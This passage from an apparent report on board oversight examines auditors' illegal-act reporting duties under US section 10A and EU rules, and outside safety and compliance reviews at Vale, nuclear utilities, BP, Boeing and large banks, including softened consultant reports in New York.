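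A committee can learn more by asking the firm directly whether inspectors reviewed the company's audit or criticised the audit partner's work on another company. The Center for Audit Quality, the accounting profession's own body, supports discussing the results of PCAOB inspections and of firms' internal ones (*Discussions with Audit Committees About Inspection Findings and Quality Control Matters*, 2019). In Britain, the FRC sends its report on an individual audit to that company's committee chair. Under the *Audit Committee* chapter of the EU's Audit Directive, committees are expected to consider regulators' inspection findings when they monitor the audit.

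Inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so the failure rate they find overstates the problems in a firm's average audit. Committees also use quality indicators, such as the hours that partners spend on the audit, staff turnover, workload and industry experience. The PCAOB published a list of 28 possible indicators in 2015. In 2024 it adopted a rule that would have made larger firms publish some of these figures, but it withdrew the rule in early 2025 before the SEC approved it. Committees can still request the figures but may struggle to compare firms that calculate them differently.

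### The steps in section 10A when the auditor finds an illegal act

Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. The U.S. Code defines an illegal act broadly, as an act or omission that violates any law or any regulation with the force of law. The steps are as follows:

1. **Assessment.** The auditor comes across information that an illegal act may have occurred. It decides whether one is likely and considers the effect on the accounts, including possible fines and damages.
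2. **Management and committee.** Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells the appropriate managers as soon as practicable and makes sure that the audit committee is adequately informed.
3. **Board.** The auditor reports directly to the full board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that senior managers and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
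4. **Regulator.** The company has one business day to notify the SEC and must give the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. **The auditor's own duty.** If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor must resign or send the SEC its report within one more business day. If it resigns, it must still send the report.

The fifth step stops an auditor from resigning quietly to avoid the duty. The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it writes in these reports. The SEC can fine a firm that wilfully fails to send one. Directors who ignore the auditor's warning may face legal claims.

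Section 10A gives the company several chances to correct itself before the SEC hears anything, so it does little to protect people outside the company who may be in danger. If the auditor learned that the ammonia company had falsified its valve records, it would have to tell managers and the committee. The auditor would report to the board under section 10A only if the fraud had a material effect on the accounts, perhaps because a fine was likely. The law also does not require the auditor to look for safety violations that have no direct and material effect on the accounts.

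### How the European duty differs

Under Article 7 of the European Union's Regulation 537/2014, an auditor that suspects fraud or other irregularities in the accounts must tell the company and invite it to investigate. If the company does not investigate, the auditor must inform the authorities that the member state has designated.

Article 12 separately requires the auditor to report promptly and directly to the company's supervisor any information that may lead to a material breach of the laws governing the company's authorisation or its particular activities, a material threat to its survival, or an adverse or qualified audit opinion. The auditor must also report if it refuses to give an opinion.

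An American company can avoid a report to the SEC by correcting the illegal act in time. Article 12 of the EU audit regulation has no such exception, and the auditor does not have to wait for the company to notify the supervisor first. The article also covers threats to the company's survival, even if nobody has broken the law, but it sets no deadline beyond "promptly". It suits banks and insurers best, because they have a supervisor that licenses them and monitors their finances. A chemical company's breach of its operating permit might count as a breach of the laws governing its activities, but the authority that receives the auditor's report may be a financial regulator with no expertise in chemical safety.

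### A case from 2006

Nature's Sunshine Products, a Utah company that sells nutritional supplements, began an internal investigation of its foreign operations in late 2005. Its audit committee appointed a special committee to oversee the work, which independent lawyers and accountants carried out. KPMG was the company's auditor. The company described what followed in its *Form 8-K* (2006), a public filing with the SEC.

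| Date in 2006 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March | The investigators tell the audit committee, with KPMG present, about control weaknesses and possible violations of law |
| 20 March | The company announces that investors should not rely on its earlier accounts |
| 26 March | KPMG meets directors without the audit committee's chair and demands changes |
| 27 March | KPMG writes that the company must dismiss its chief executive and remove the chair from the board by 29 March |
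| 29 March | The chief executive steps down from his posts but remains an employee; another director becomes chair of the audit committee |
| 30 March | The former chair offers to leave the board; KPMG insists that the chief executive leave the company by 5 p.m. the next day |
| Friday 31 March | The board asks for more time until Monday; KPMG refuses, reports to the board under section 10A and resigns |
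| Monday 3 April | The company's deadline to notify the SEC; it also publishes KPMG's letter |

KPMG (2006) wrote in its resignation letter that electronic evidence indicated the chief executive had misled it at least twice and had approved a payment that broke the law against bribing foreign officials. It also wrote that the audit committee's chair had known about the false statements and had not told the auditor. KPMG therefore could not rely on the usual route through the committee and had to ask for a meeting without the chair.

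If the company had missed Monday's deadline, KPMG would have had to send its own report to the SEC by Tuesday 4 April, even though it had already resigned. Section 10A notices are confidential, so the company's public filings do not include one. The SEC already knew about the possible violations because the company had disclosed them voluntarily in March.

The company and KPMG disagreed about whether the board had done enough. The company said that the investigators considered its interim steps appropriate. KPMG told the SEC, in a letter attached to the company's *Form 8-K/A* (2006), that the investigators had recommended dismissing the chief executive and that a member of the special committee had confirmed this on 30 March. In a second *Form 8-K/A* (2006), the company replied that the chief executive had stepped down at the board's request, but it did not address KPMG's point about the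 recommendation.

KPMG's resignation left Nature's Sunshine Products without an auditor for about ten months. Nasdaq removed the company's shares on 5 April because it had not filed its required reports, and investors waited until October 2008 for audited accounts for 2005 to 2007. In January 2009, after the chief executive had returned to his job, the SEC revoked the registration of the shares (*In the Matter of Nature's Sunshine Products, Inc*, 2009).

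In July 2009 the company and two executives, including the chief executive, settled SEC charges over cash payments to Brazilian customs officials in 2000 and 2001, without admitting or denying the charges. The company paid $600,000 and the two men $25,000 each, according to the SEC's *Nature's Sunshine Products, Inc., Douglas Faggioli and Craig D. Huff* (2009). Pressure from KPMG led to a new audit committee chair within days but did not permanently remove the chief executive. KPMG's resignation also added to the delay for investors, although the company's accounts already needed extensive repair.

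### Why auditors seldom use section 10A

The SEC received only 29 section 10A reports from 1996 to May 2003, according to *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) by GAO, Congress's audit office. Ten of the companies were then under investigation, eight had faced SEC action, and the SEC had closed the other 11 cases without formal action. The SEC received about 2,800 filings about changes of auditor in the 2002 financial year alone, though many changes have nothing to do with wrongdoing. In its *Supporting Statement* for Rule 10A-1 (2025), the SEC put the average at about five section 10A reports a year over 29 years, which implies roughly 145 in total.

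The American accountants' professional body told GAO that the main reason for the low number of reports is probably that boards usually act once the auditor warns them. The SEC also says the rule gives auditors extra leverage over managers. If so, the low number could mean that the threat of a report to the SEC works, because it gives managers a strong reason to correct the accounts or dismiss the person responsible.

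The number could also be low because auditors fail to report. GAO's *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000) found that the SEC had received six reports by December 1999 and had identified seven other cases that might have required one. The SEC concluded that four of these did not, and the other three were under active enforcement. By May 2003, the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report.

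An auditor can also resign too early to trigger the duty. If it no longer trusts the managers, it may leave before deciding whether an illegal act is likely or how much it affects the accounts, and so avoid a long dispute with a client it no longer wants. The company's public notice of the change must still include any warning from the auditor that it could no longer rely on managers' statements. In two months of 2011, more than 24 companies based in China reported auditor resignations, accounting irregularities or both, and some of the auditors' letters mentioned possible illegal acts under section 10A.

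Outsiders cannot easily tell which explanation matters most. Francine McKenna (2012), a journalist who covers the accounting industry, asked the SEC for the number of section 10A reports from 2007 to September 2011, a period that included the financial crisis. The SEC refused because the reports are investigative records. It also told her that it had found no records of cases against auditors for failing to report illegal acts in those years.

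## How do boards in mining, nuclear power, chemicals and aviation use outside safety reviewers?

Rule 10A-3 determines who hires the financial auditor of an American listed company, but no general rule does the same for the engineers who check a company's dams, reactors or refineries. Each industry has therefore developed its own arrangement, usually after a disaster. How much a board learns from these reviews depends heavily on who selects the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see, who receives the report and who may publish it.

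### Mining: the stability declaration at Brumadinho

Mines grind up ore to extract metal. They store the leftover mixture of fine rock and water, called tailings, in ponds behind dams that operators often build partly from the tailings themselves. On 25 January 2019, one of these dams collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen, which stood below the dam. According to Public Eye's *When commodity traders get caught*, 272 people died, counting the unborn children of two pregnant women.

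Brazilian rules required mine operators to file regular declarations that their dams were stable. In 2018 Vale obtained these declarations from the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Vale chose the firm, paid it and received its reports.

Engineers judge a dam by its factor of safety, which is its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1.0 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of about 1.09 for Vale's Brumadinho dam in a sudden loss of strength, the kind of failure that later occurred. Common guidance called for 1.3, but they adopted a minimum of 1.05, citing a scientific article, and declared the dam stable. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho*, the inquiry committee that Vale's board set up after the disaster found that the article was never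 meant to establish minimum factors. The committee also identified a conflict of interest, because TÜV SÜD had accepted a considerably larger consultancy contract from Vale around the time of the audit.

TÜV SÜD replies that the declaration described the dam's condition when Vale received it, and that a long accompanying report explained what Vale had to do and avoid. Other evidence partly supports this. *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre) reports that TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had raised problems with the dam's drainage in March 2018, and that Vale largely ignored its recommendations. Experts appointed by Vale's lawyers later concluded that a persistently high water level had helped cause the collapse (Claims Journal, 2019).

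However, the warnings were in the long report, so a director who saw only the declaration would have learned that the dam had passed but not that the engineers had lowered the pass mark. Munich prosecutors are still investigating TÜV SÜD's role and said in May 2026 that they expected to finish by the end of the year or early in 2027.

### Mining: what the tailings standard changed

After the Brumadinho dam collapse, the UN's environment agency, an association of large mining companies and a network of investors sponsored the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* (2020). It requires each operator to name an accountable executive, who answers directly to the chief executive for the safety of the operator's dams and communicates regularly with the board of directors. The executive can delegate tasks but not accountability, and the directors must document how they hold the executive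 to account.

For dams whose failure would have "very high" or "extreme" consequences, the operator must also appoint an independent tailings review board, a panel of outside engineers with no directors on it. These ratings usually mean that a failure would probably kill more than ten people. The members cannot have worked on the dam's design or operation. They review the dam from planning to closure and certify in writing that they follow best practices for avoiding conflicts of interest.

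A contractor must also carry out a full safety review of these dams at least every five years, and of other dams at least every ten. The same contractor cannot do two reviews in a row. Unlike the EU's rules for auditors, the standard does not cap the other work a reviewer can sell to the operator, so a contract like TÜV SÜD's would be covered only by the engineers' own certificate.

The review board reports to the accountable executive, whose work it is judging. The standard does require one kind of review to go straight to the directors. This review checks the operator's whole system for managing tailings, at least every three years for dangerous dams, but the operator's own senior employees can carry it out. Directors could therefore receive a report from company staff without seeing the outside engineers' criticisms. A safety committee can avoid this by asking for the review board's reports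 and meeting its chair without managers present.

Operators must publish a summary of the material findings of their dam safety reviews, but they set their own criteria for what counts as material. The standard does not require them to publish the review board's reports. If an operator refuses a request for safety information, it must explain why.

The standard binds only the companies that adopt it. Members of the mining association, who represent about a third of the industry, were to conform within three to five years of August 2020, according to Mining Weekly's *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management puts communities at the forefront*. When the new Global Tailings Management Institute appointed its board, it still had to develop a framework for independent audits of conformance, according to Mining Technology's *Global Tailings Management Institute board*. Engineering News' *Independent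 tailings management body launched to oversee conformance with global standard* described plans for the institute to charge fees and have directors from inside and outside the industry.

### Nuclear power: review boards and evaluation by peers

A permanent industry body has reviewed safety at American nuclear utilities for more than 40 years, and the utilities also have reviewers of their own. Each utility has a safety review board, typically made up of senior company staff and outsiders such as retired plant managers and former regulators. The members visit the plants several times a year, read incident reports, question managers and usually report to the utility's chief nuclear officer or chief executive. The utility chooses and pays the members. Some utilities also have a committee of directors for nuclear operations, which can invite the review board's chair to speak.

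Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), their industry body, in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO regularly evaluates every plant and the corporate offices that support it, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO picks the evaluation team, which includes staff on loan from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews at work. Utilities Service Alliance (2019) described a trial of a revised method at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota that also covered engineering and how managers ran the organisation. After an evaluation, INPO gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (the best) to 5.

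Utilities pay for INPO through membership dues and also control it. According to a description that the NRC published, INPO's board at the time consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities. A council of outsiders, including scientists and business executives, advises the board but cannot overrule it.

This arrangement solves part of the hiring problem. The industry as a whole controls the reviewer, but no single utility can choose a lenient team, cut the reviewer's fee or replace the reviewer after a bad rating. Utilities also have a selfish interest in strict evaluations of one another, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees therefore called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

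INPO gives its rating to the utility's chief executive. It has traditionally also shared ratings with the other chief executives at a private annual conference, which embarrasses poor performers. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment early the next year, and the owner's two most senior executives soon left. Peer pressure appears to have helped, but it came after the regulator had acted.

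The public cannot read INPO's evaluations. The NRC can see them and keeps some INPO documents, but when someone requested several of these documents in 2019, INPO told the NRC that it considered them confidential commercial information (NRC, 2019). A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold reports of this kind. Before that ruling, two members of Congress asked whether the NRC was making good use of the evaluations, which led GAO (1991) to examine the NRC's relationship with INPO.

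Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own, also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. A bad rating therefore costs a utility money even if nobody outside the industry hears about it. But this insurer covers damage to the utilities' own plants and the cost of long shutdowns. Other policies cover harm to the public, so the premium gives directors only an indirect reason to protect people who live near the plants.

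Some critics think INPO is too strict. The engineer and blogger Jack Devanney (Devanney) argues that large utilities control it and do not welcome new competitors, and that it pursues safety with no regard for cost. He says a plant pays about as much in INPO dues as in liability insurance premiums. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether INPO is too strict or too lenient because they cannot compare its ratings with what later happened at each plant.

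Both kinds of reviewer can miss serious problems. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years, even though the plant had a safety review board and INPO visited regularly.

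### Chemicals: the Baker panel at BP

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. In August the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot impose fines, urged BP's directors to commission an independent panel on safety at the company's American refineries. BP set up the panel, with James Baker, a former US secretary of state, as chair.

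Baker, Bowman and colleagues (2007), in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel*, reproduced the panel's charter. BP's chief executive appointed the members and decided whether they were independent, even though the panel would be judging the oversight he was responsible for. BP also paid. But the charter gave the panel a lot of protection once it existed:

- Only a majority of the panel could remove a member, and only for good cause.
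- The panel could hire its own staff and experts, and see any document, site or employee except legally privileged material.
- BP could ask for factual corrections, but the panel controlled the text.
- BP had to pass the report to the CSB, its workforce and the public.

The panel distinguished personal safety (falls and vehicle accidents) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions). BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe, but a refinery can prevent most falls while its pressure systems decay. Managers also combined the refineries' figures as they reported them upwards, so senior executives could not always see which site was in trouble.

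From 1999 to 2005, managers gave a committee of BP's directors annual safety reports. The panel nevertheless found a "substantial gulf" between the company's actual performance and its perception of it. The directors had relied on what managers told them and had not made sure that BP had an effective process safety system. BP's own safety audits relied heavily on internal auditors, focused on legal compliance and kept finding the same problems.

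One discovery resembles the valve example from the first section. In March 2006 the panel's consultants visited the Whiting refinery in Indiana and found pressure building up between several relief valves and the metal discs that protect them, which could have stopped the system from relieving dangerous pressure. The operators' own logs had shown higher pressure than intended at seven of eight valves over the previous two years, but the company had not treated this as a safety problem.

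The panel and the CSB disagreed about BP's cost-cutting. The panel said it had too little information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety spending to save money. CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported this more favourably to BP, as a finding of no evidence of intentional cuts, and contrasted it with the CSB's charge of "drastic cost-cutting". The CSB later wrote that, after three major accidents at Texas City in 2004, executives had told the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by another 25%. The panel's charter barred it from assigning blame for past events, so it was poorly placed to settle the question.

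### Chemicals: BP's independent expert and the Deepwater Horizon

The panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years and publish the monitor's findings on BP's progress each year. In May 2007 the board appointed Duane Wilson, a retired ConocoPhillips executive who had served on the panel, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007). He knew the refineries well, but he would be checking recommendations he had helped write, so he might be slow to see what they had missed. He reported to the chair of the board's safety committee, which was to publish a report based on his assessment, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems*.

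Over the next five years, Wilson credited BP with steady progress but kept listing unfinished work, including engineering studies of the refineries' automatic shutdown systems. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, said BP had accepted 220 of 228 recommendations from a separate expert, whom BP had hired with OSHA's agreement. But OSHA alleged that BP had not carried out four that concerned these systems.

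On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months. This risk was outside Wilson's job, which covered BP's five American refineries. Drilling belonged to a different part of the company.

The CSB had asked for a panel on refineries because a refinery had exploded, and BP's board built Wilson's job around the panel's recommendations. The directors therefore had an outside expert on refining, where the last disaster had happened, but none on offshore drilling. There were warning signs offshore. A speaker at a 2010 U.S. Senate hearing counted 30 deaths and 514 fires across the industry on rigs in American federal waters from 2006 to 2009. Some of what the panel criticised at BP, such as the use of injury rates to judge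 the risk of major accidents, could have affected any part of the company.

In 2012 BP's board appointed another independent expert, Carl Sandlin, to check how the company was carrying out the recommendations of its own investigation into the blowout. The outside review again followed the accident. To avoid this pattern, a committee could rank all the company's operations by the harm they could do and ask who outside the company has recently checked each one.

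The CSB had also recommended that BP appoint a director with experience of refineries and process safety, because no director had that background at the time of the explosion. BP added several directors with relevant experience and had an outside refinery expert advise the safety committee. The agency accepted these steps as a suitable alternative in May 2016, nine years after making the recommendation (CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*).

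### Aviation: Boeing's safety committee and the expert panel

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down because of faulty readings from a sensor. No committee of Boeing's board was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, which became central to a later shareholder lawsuit. In 2019 the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, which oversees the design, production and operation of Boeing's products.

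Congress ordered the most thorough outside review since then. Boeing employees approve some designs and aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to convene experts to examine the safety culture of companies with these powers. The panel began work on Boeing in early 2023. Its 24 members included people from airlines, manufacturers, labour unions, NASA and the FAA. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, interviewed over 250 people and visited six sites.

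The panel published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and found that many employees did not understand Boeing's safety procedures or trust its reporting channels. Boeing had reorganised the unit that does work for the FAA, which reduced but did not eliminate managers' opportunities to retaliate against its staff. By then, the board's Aerospace Safety Committee had existed for more than four years. If the committee learned about safety mainly from senior managers, it was hearing from the group whose view differed most from that of factory workers.

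In January 2024, weeks before the panel reported, part of the fuselage blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Boeing hired Kirkland Donald, a retired admiral, to review its quality controls with a team of outside experts and make recommendations to the chief executive and the Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing chose and paid Donald, and did not promise to publish his findings. Donald and Frank Bowman of the Baker panel had both run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which suggests that boards draw on a small circle of people for this work.

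The FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month and gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to improve quality. Boeing replaced its chief executive in August 2024 and tied more of its executives' bonuses to safety and quality. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who was acting for the regulator to approve a plane that did not meet standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The expert panel had warned about this kind of pressure. In October, after reviewing Boeing's production, the FAA raised the limit to 42 a month.

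### The terms side by side

| Reviewer | Who selects it | Who pays | What it may see | Who receives the report | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD at Brumadinho | Vale | Vale | The dam and Vale's data on it | Vale; the authorities receive the declaration | Vale |
| Independent tailings review board | The operator | The operator | The dam's design, operation and monitoring | The accountable executive | The operator, with no duty to publish |
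| Nuclear safety review board | The utility | The utility | Plant records and staff | Usually the chief nuclear officer or chief executive | The utility, which normally keeps it private |
| INPO evaluation team | INPO | All member utilities, through dues | The plant and its corporate support | The utility's chief executive; the NRC has access | Normally nobody |
| Baker panel | BP's chief executive, on criteria the CSB suggested | BP | Everything except legally privileged material | BP's chief executive, the CSB, staff and the public | BP had to publish the panel's text |
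| BP's independent expert | BP's board | BP | BP's five US refineries | The board's safety committee | The committee |
| Donald's review at Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | Quality controls at Boeing's factories and over suppliers | The chief executive and the board's safety committee | Boeing |
| FAA expert panel on Boeing | The FAA, as Congress required | The FAA | Boeing documents, sites and staff | The FAA and Congress | The FAA, which made it public |

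BP's independent expert is the only reviewer in the table whom a company's board appointed. In most of the other cases, the company's managers chose the reviewer or received the findings first, an arrangement Rule 10A-3 was written to prevent in financial auditing. A safety committee could adopt most of that rule through its own charter, without a new law.

Whether to publish a reviewer's findings is a harder choice. Plant staff may speak more freely to INPO's teams because what they say will not reach newspapers or lawyers, but residents near a plant then have to trust ratings they cannot see. The Baker panel had wide access and still published its report, but it was a one-time review after 15 deaths, when BP badly needed to show that it was cooperating. A company that has not had an accident has less reason to accept both wide access and publication. It could instead let the reviewer write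 a short public conclusion and a detailed private report, provided that the reviewer controls the wording of both. At Brumadinho, that would have helped only if the public conclusion had included the dam's safety factor and the minimum that TÜV SÜD's engineers had chosen.

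## What changes when a regulator orders or approves the outside review?

Vale chose its own dam engineers, and BP's chief executive chose the Baker panel. Banking regulators have much more say over outside reviews. They examine banks with their own staff, and after a serious failure they can make a bank pay an outsider to investigate, often someone the regulator must approve first. This makes it harder for managers to influence the reviewer, and it may leave a board committee with little control over a review its company pays for.

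### Bank risk committees and resident examiners

In Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, Congress directed the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks, to require risk committees at the parent companies of large banks. The Fed did so through Regulation YY. *Risk committee requirement for publicly traded bank holding companies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the committee to approve the group's risk-management policies and oversee how they operate worldwide.

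The rule first applied to listed groups with $10 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold in 2018, and it was $50 billion in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, groups with $100 billion or more face stricter rules until they stay below that level for four quarters in a row. Their committee must have a board-approved charter and oversee only risk, a condition already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017).

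Regulation YY applies its detailed independence test only to the committee's chair, whereas Rule 10A-3 requires every member of an audit committee to be independent. The chair cannot have worked for the group in the past three years or be a close relative of a recent executive officer, and must count as independent under securities rules. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a group with no listed shares must show the Fed that its chair would pass a stock exchange's test, so Regulation YY covers companies that Rule 10A-3 does not. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex firm.

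The parent company of Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when the bank collapsed in March 2023, but the group had gone without a chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's own review found that managers had not given directors enough information about risks and that directors had not held managers to account. The Fed's supervisors had 31 open findings against the group, about three times the average for similar groups, but had not forced it to fix the problems.

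Some examiners work on the premises of the largest banks all year. GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also keeps teams on site at large mortgage companies. Banks have to open their books to these examiners. "We get to see whatever we want," Daniel Stipano, an OCC lawyer, testified at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Outsourcing Accountability* (2013). The bank helps pay for this supervision through compulsory fees, but it cannot choose or dismiss the examiners.

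The committee receives the examiners' criticisms and must make sure managers respond. It cannot tell the examiners what to look at, and it normally cannot publish their findings because they are confidential by law. The examiners also judge the directors' oversight.

Examiners can still miss a large problem. About 65 OCC examiners worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its traders in London lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trades out of its routine reports to the OCC, and that examiners had not followed up when other reports stopped arriving. Examiners who work inside a bank for years may also come to share its managers' views. The OCC therefore rotates the lead examiners at large banks, and federal law requires senior examiners to wait a year after leaving the government before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

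### The foreclosure review of 2011 to 2013

When examiners find serious violations, a regulator can issue a consent order, a binding order that the bank accepts without a trial. The order may require the bank to hire an independent consultant. Senator Sherrod Brown said at the same hearing that nearly a third of the OCC's legal actions from 2008 to early 2013 included this requirement.

The largest use of such consultants began after reports in 2010 that mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and handle foreclosures, had signed foreclosure papers without checking them. In April 2011 regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire consultants to look for borrowers harmed by errors in 2009 and 2010 and recommend compensation. The servicers proposed the consultants. The OCC and the Fed vetted the consultants' independence and approved their contracts, and the OCC later dismissed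 one over concerns about its independence, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013).

About 4.4 million borrowers were eligible for review, and consultants had more than 800,000 loans to examine. A single file could exceed 2,000 pages and take 50 hours to check. By November 2012 the servicers had paid consultants $1.9 billion, and no borrower had received any compensation, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Established Standards for and Provides Oversight of Banks’ Use of Independent* (2017).

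By the end of the year the consultants had finished only about 114,000 files, according to figures that regulators gave House Oversight Committee Democrats (2013). Spending had reached about $2 billion by then, or roughly $17,500 for each finished file, although the money also paid for setting up the reviews and for work on unfinished files. Consultants expected to need at least $2 billion more.

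In January 2013 regulators began to replace the reviews with payments. Fifteen of the 16 servicers then involved agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash, an average of about $900 per eligible borrower, and to provide $6 billion in help to prevent foreclosures. Borrowers received between $300 and $125,000, depending on the features of their loans. Most received payments without anyone having established whether their servicer had harmed them.

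GAO judged the cash total reasonable. The consultants had found financial harm in 6.5% of finished files, and the OCC projected $1.2 billion in compensation from that rate. Even using the highest rate for any one servicer, 23.9%, GAO estimated $3.7 billion, less than the servicers agreed to pay. GAO was more critical of the $6 billion, because most of the servicers it interviewed expected to meet their share through activities they were already carrying out.

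The reviews were hard to compare. One consultant used about 2,600 test questions and another 16,000. GAO found that regulators had changed their guidance during the work, had not specified important details of the sampling and had not compared the consultants' methods. At one servicer, a consultant had finished 22% of the files and found harm in 0.6% of them. At another, the consultant had finished 57% and found harm in 23.9%. The second servicer may have treated borrowers much worse, or its consultant may have looked harder, and the regulators had no good way to tell. The OCC had also not tested the individual reviews comprehensively and directly, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Improvement Needed in OCC's Oversight of Foreclosure Related Consent Orders* (2013).

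The way the servicers paid for the work gave consultants little reason to limit it. American Banker reported that one servicer expected to pay the accounting firm PwC $250 million, or $12,500 for each of 20,000 loans, and to pay harmed homeowners only $35 million to $60 million. The regulator set the scope but did not pay for the work, and the servicer could not narrow it without the regulator's consent.

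Directors had little influence either. The OCC's orders required each board to set up a committee, with most members from outside management, to monitor compliance. But the regulators had approved the consultant's contract, so the committee could not change the review's scope. Because the review ended early, most boards never received a finished count of the customers their company had harmed. The committees still had to follow up the orders' other demands, such as better oversight of foreclosure lawyers.

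The public learned even less. The OCC knew that one of the seven consulting firms had repeatedly failed to meet its standards, but Stipano refused to name the firm at the hearing because the information was confidential.

### The OCC's later standards

The OCC's *Use and Review of Independent Consultants in Enforcement Actions* (November 2013) requires a bank to disclose at least three years of a proposed consultant's earlier work for it. The OCC will reject a consultant who has already reviewed the transactions in question. The contract must allow the OCC to see drafts and working papers, meet the consultant privately, hear about serious disagreements and order the bank to end the contract.

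The consultant may consider the bank's views but must reach its own conclusions. Its final report goes to the board, which approves a plan to address the findings, and the bank cannot start the plan until the OCC has reviewed it. The board remains responsible for fixing the problems. Under these terms, the bank is still the consultant's client but loses much of a client's usual power, including the power to keep a consultant the regulator wants removed.

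The Treasury Office of Inspector General checked five later orders and found that OCC offices had generally followed the standards, except for one missing approval by a senior official. The check covered the OCC's procedures, so it provides little evidence on whether consultants' reports became more accurate.

### Softened reports in New York

New York State's banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, found that some consultants had let banks weaken reports meant for regulators. Its first case, in June 2013, concerned work by Deloitte's financial advisory arm for Standard Chartered, a British bank. The department said Deloitte had removed a recommendation from a report on money-laundering controls at the bank's request and given the bank confidential information about other clients. Deloitte paid $10 million and accepted a 12-month suspension from new consulting work of this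 kind at banks the department regulated.

In the second case, PwC reviewed past wire transfers at Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ, which had deleted transfer information that could have revealed dealings with Iran and other countries under sanctions. PwC warned in a draft report that it would have done the review differently if it had known about the bank's instructions to delete information. Under pressure from the bank's executives, PwC replaced the warning with a statement that the instructions had not affected the review. In August 2014 PwC agreed to a $25 million payment and a two-year suspension of its regulatory advisory unit, according to Reuters' *PwC settles with New York regulator over work with Bank of Tokyo*. The bank paid a further $315 million for pressing PwC to change the report, according to DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014).

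The third firm was Promontory, a consultancy that employed many former regulators. Standard Chartered paid it about $54.5 million to review transactions from 2009 to 2011. The New York State Department of Financial Services (2015) concluded that Promontory lacked independent judgement and softened its reports, sometimes at the suggestion of the bank or its lawyers. Promontory disputed this and accused the department of "regulatory overreach" (Zagaris, 2016). Two weeks later it settled for $15 million and a six-month limit on new work that required the department's confidential information. It also agreed to record any change it makes to a report at a client's suggestion, according to American Banker.

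Standard Chartered's next outside reviewer was a monitor who reported directly to the regulator. The bank accepted the monitor and paid $340 million in a 2012 settlement over transactions worth at least $250 billion, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services, Regarding Standard Chartered* (2012). The monitor found undisclosed faults in the bank's system for spotting suspicious payments. In August 2014 the bank paid another $300 million, and the monitor's term was extended by two years.

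Reporting directly to the regulator probably helped, but the monitor also tested the bank's current system, while Deloitte and Promontory had mostly reviewed past transactions. The monitor also arrived when the bank was already in serious trouble.

A committee could guard against softened reports without waiting for a regulator. It could ask the consultant for every draft and a list of the changes that managers or lawyers requested, with the consultant's reasons for accepting each one. In PwC's case, the list would have shown that the warning had been removed.

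### Skilled-person reviews in Britain

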